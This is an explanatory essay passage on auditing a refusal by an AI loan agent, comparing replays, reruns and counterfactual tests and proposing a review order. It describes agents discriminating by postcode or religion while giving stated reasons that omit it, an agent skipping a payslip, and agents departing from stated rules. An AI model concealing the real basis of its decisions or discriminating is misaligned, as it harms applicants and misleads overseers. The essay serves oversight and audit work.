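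- Postcode: the bank lets the agent approve ratios up to 0.45 if the rest of the file is strong. The agent does this for people with her finances in other districts but not in hers, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority.
- Brother's loan: €200 of her payments is for a loan she co-signed for her brother, who has made every payment for three years. The agent never asks who pays.

The postcode version needs the extra rule about ratios up to 0.45, because under a strict limit the agent would have refused her wherever she lived. The bank has kept the version of the agent that refused her. Without it, a rerun could give a different result for an unrelated reason, as with Han's case 2270. The agent always makes the same decision on the same file, except in the skipped payslip version.

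| Hidden error | Frozen replay | Live rerun | Rerun with one input changed | Agent's stated reason | Hearing with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated debt | Refuses | Refuses until the bureau corrects its file | Approves with debts of €1,250 | Matches the run; shows her the wrong debt figure | Finds it if she checks the debts |
| Unlawful limit | Refuses | Refuses | Approves with a limit of 0.45 | Matches the run; names the limit | Finds it if someone knows the law |
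| Skipped payslip | Refuses; the trace shows one payslip opened | Refuses one time in five | Misleading unless repeated | Matches the run; shows her the wrong income | Finds it if someone compares the income with the payslips |
| Postcode | Refuses | Refuses | Approves with another postcode | Leaves out the postcode | Probably misses it without test results |
| Brother's loan | Refuses | Refuses | Approves with debts of €1,250, if anyone thinks to try it | Matches the run; leaves out who pays | Finds it if she mentions it or the reviewer asks |

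### What the matching refusals rule out

The frozen replay ends in a refusal whichever error the bank made. It is useful only because someone can read the stored trace and notice that the agent opened just one of the two payslips.

For this, the recorder has to keep more than the names of the tools an agent calls. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) again found that agents repeated their decisions across runs far more often than their tool calls. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs, but in one run it worded a search differently and found no record of similar cases. A log of tool names alone would not have shown this difference, nor would it show that a loan agent had opened the same payslip twice.

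The live rerun can reveal the skipped payslip. If that were the error, the chance of ten reruns all ending in refusal would be about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰), so a bank that gets ten refusals has practically ruled it out. But the bank still can't tell whether any of the other four errors occurred, because each of them would also produce ten refusals.

The agent's stated reason is faithful in every version except the postcode one, because in the others the ratio it calculated led to the refusal. A bank could test thoroughly whether that reason is faithful and still refuse her because of a debt she had repaid.

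In the postcode version, the letter is accurate about the ratio but leaves out why the agent didn't make an exception. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar behaviour in a real model. They varied one sentence about religion in invented loan applications and left the finances unchanged. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one application and less important than good credit in the other, without citing religion in either. Over 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

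The bias can also go the other way. Bowen, Price and colleagues, in *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, report that language models approved Black mortgage applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with otherwise identical files. The gap was wider for people with high debt-to-income ratios, like the woman in the example. A bank therefore can't infer the direction of its own agent's bias from published results.

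### Telling a postcode from bad luck

An investigator who suspects the postcode could easily mistake the skipped payslip for discrimination. If the real error was the skipped payslip and he reruns the woman's file once with a different postcode, the agent has an 80% chance of opening both payslips this time and approving her. He would then wrongly conclude that the postcode caused the refusal.

Trying more postcodes doesn't solve the problem. With six, the chance that the agent's decisions are not all the same is

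1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶ ≈ 74%

while two runs of the unchanged file disagree only 32% of the time. Comparing these two figures would make the postcode look important even though it has no effect. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found this mistake in an earlier draft of their own study, which tests agents for discrimination in hiring, lending and medical triage. They had compared the spread of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity, but chance alone would produce about 2.25.

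The investigator should instead compare six altered files with six runs of the unchanged one, and repeat the comparison several times. In the postcode version, the unchanged file would always lead to refusal and the altered ones to approval. In the skipped payslip version, about one run in five would end in refusal in both sets.

Real effects may be much harder to see in one person's file. If a bias raised everyone's chance of approval by 3.7 percentage points, running each version of her file 30 times would show a difference of only about one approval on average. To detect the bias, the investigator would need many other applications, which the bank has and the applicant doesn't.

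Even if a test finds no bias against her group, her refusal could still be bad luck. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), three AI systems chose remedies for consumer complaints about financial companies. AI models had rewritten each complaint in styles associated with different ages, education levels and social backgrounds. In the final test, the share of complaints that received money differed between groups by no more than 0.5 percentage points, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time.

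The investigator also has to check the altered file. The rewriting models in Priest's study were told to preserve every fact, but two AI checkers found material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites they examined. An edit can also change too little. Changing only the postcode might leave a similar clue to race elsewhere in the file, such as the applicant's university, which *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) used as a proxy.

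The agent may also handle the altered file badly. *InsClaimBench* (2026) found that language models judging insurance claims became less reliable when the facts changed. The models made the right payout decision in 74–80% of claims, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48–73%. The investigator should therefore check the ratio the agent calculates as well as its decision.

### Who has to know what

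Lowering the debt figure to €1,250 produces an approval both for the outdated debt and for the brother's loan. If the woman has repaid a loan, €1,250 is the correct figure. If her brother is making the payments, the bureau's €1,450 is also accurate, because she would have to pay if he stopped. A reviewer would have to judge how likely that is, and could reasonably still refuse her.

The woman is the only person in the example who knows about her brother's payments, but she may not realise that they matter. Huang and Grote's case workers are meant to help with this. In the postcode version, she knows where she lives but cannot see how the agent treats people elsewhere. To challenge the unlawful limit, she needs a lawyer, or a reviewer who knows the law and has the authority to set the limit aside. Even then she might not get the loan, because the bank would have to assess her again under a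 lawful rule.

As with Aisha's mortgage, a counterfactual explanation would help her only if the bank happened to choose the right one. She would notice the outdated debt if the bank told her she needed debt payments of €1,360, and the skipped payslip if it told her she needed an income of €3,625.

With a standard checklist, the result depends less on what she thinks to ask. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 100 debt-collection cases that a California court had decided by default, which normally happens when the person sued does not respond. The auditors used a checklist of legal requirements and found that 37 cases had errors that should have led to amended petitions. Four had defects serious enough that the court should not have granted judgment. A loan reviewer's checklist could include comparing the recorded income with every payslip.

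Borrowers in the EU now have a better claim to a review. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reports that member states must apply the rules of a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026. The text reproduced by Lawplayer covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person also takes part. It lets the consumer obtain an explanation, give her point of view and request a review. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other circumstances. That requirement would help her with the outdated debt, and arguably with her brother's loan. But these rights do not expressly include seeing the trace, so she might have less evidence at a real review than at the hearing in the table.

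### Where the example makes things easy

The live rerun is good at detecting the skipped payslip because the agent usually opens both payslips. If the agent skipped a payslip in 80% of runs, five reruns would all end in refusal about a third of the time. If it always skipped one, live reruns would never reveal the mistake.

The example also assumes a complete record. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the shortened records still agreed perfectly with one another. A check for missing required tools caught only 24 of the deletions, while comparing the records with a separate log caught all 48. If the system that stores the payslips keeps an access log, a reviewer should therefore compare the agent's trace with it.

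Another assumption is that the agent applies the 0.40 limit as written. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* describes a poker agent that correctly stated a numerical rule telling it to raise, but called instead because it considered its hand marginal. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically did not eliminate such mistakes, and 96.4% of those that remained were too cautious. A lending agent with the same tendency might refuse someone at 0.39, so the reviewer should check the agent's arithmetic and its conclusion separately.

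Finally, real files can contain several errors. Suppose the woman's debts are really €1,400 and her income €3,550. Correcting only the debts gives a ratio of 0.412, and correcting only the income gives 0.408, so the agent would refuse her both times. Correcting both gives 0.394, and the agent would approve her. An investigator who changed one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither error mattered.

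### An order of review

A reviewer should start with the steps that preserve evidence or cost little, and leave the experiments until the facts are right:

1. Save the trace, the documents, the lending rules and the version of the agent that made the decision. An engineer has to do this before anything changes.
2. Send the woman the figures and documents behind the refusal. Ask whether anything is wrong or missing, and whether anyone else pays any of the debts.
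3. Compare the trace with the documents and with logs from other systems, whether or not she has noticed a problem. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with telemetry logs, shows why this is worth doing. Of 216 failed runs, 123 passed a check of the final answer alone, but checking the linked records revealed at least one additional failure in 202.
4. Ask a lawyer whether the bank may use the limit. No rerun can answer this.
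5. Run the original file again about ten times, with the stored documents, to see how much the agent's decision varies.
6. Change the postcode and other details that could stand in for a protected trait, and compare the results with an equal number of unchanged runs. Someone who knows discrimination law and the local area should choose the details.
7. Correct every error together and have a person with authority to approve the loan decide the application afresh.

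If the second step shows that the woman repaid a loan, and nothing else in her file counts against her, the reviewer can go straight to the new decision. She shouldn't have to wait for the postcode tests. But the bank should still complete those tests and the legal check, because correcting her debt record wouldn't help other applicants affected by an unlawful limit or a biased agent.
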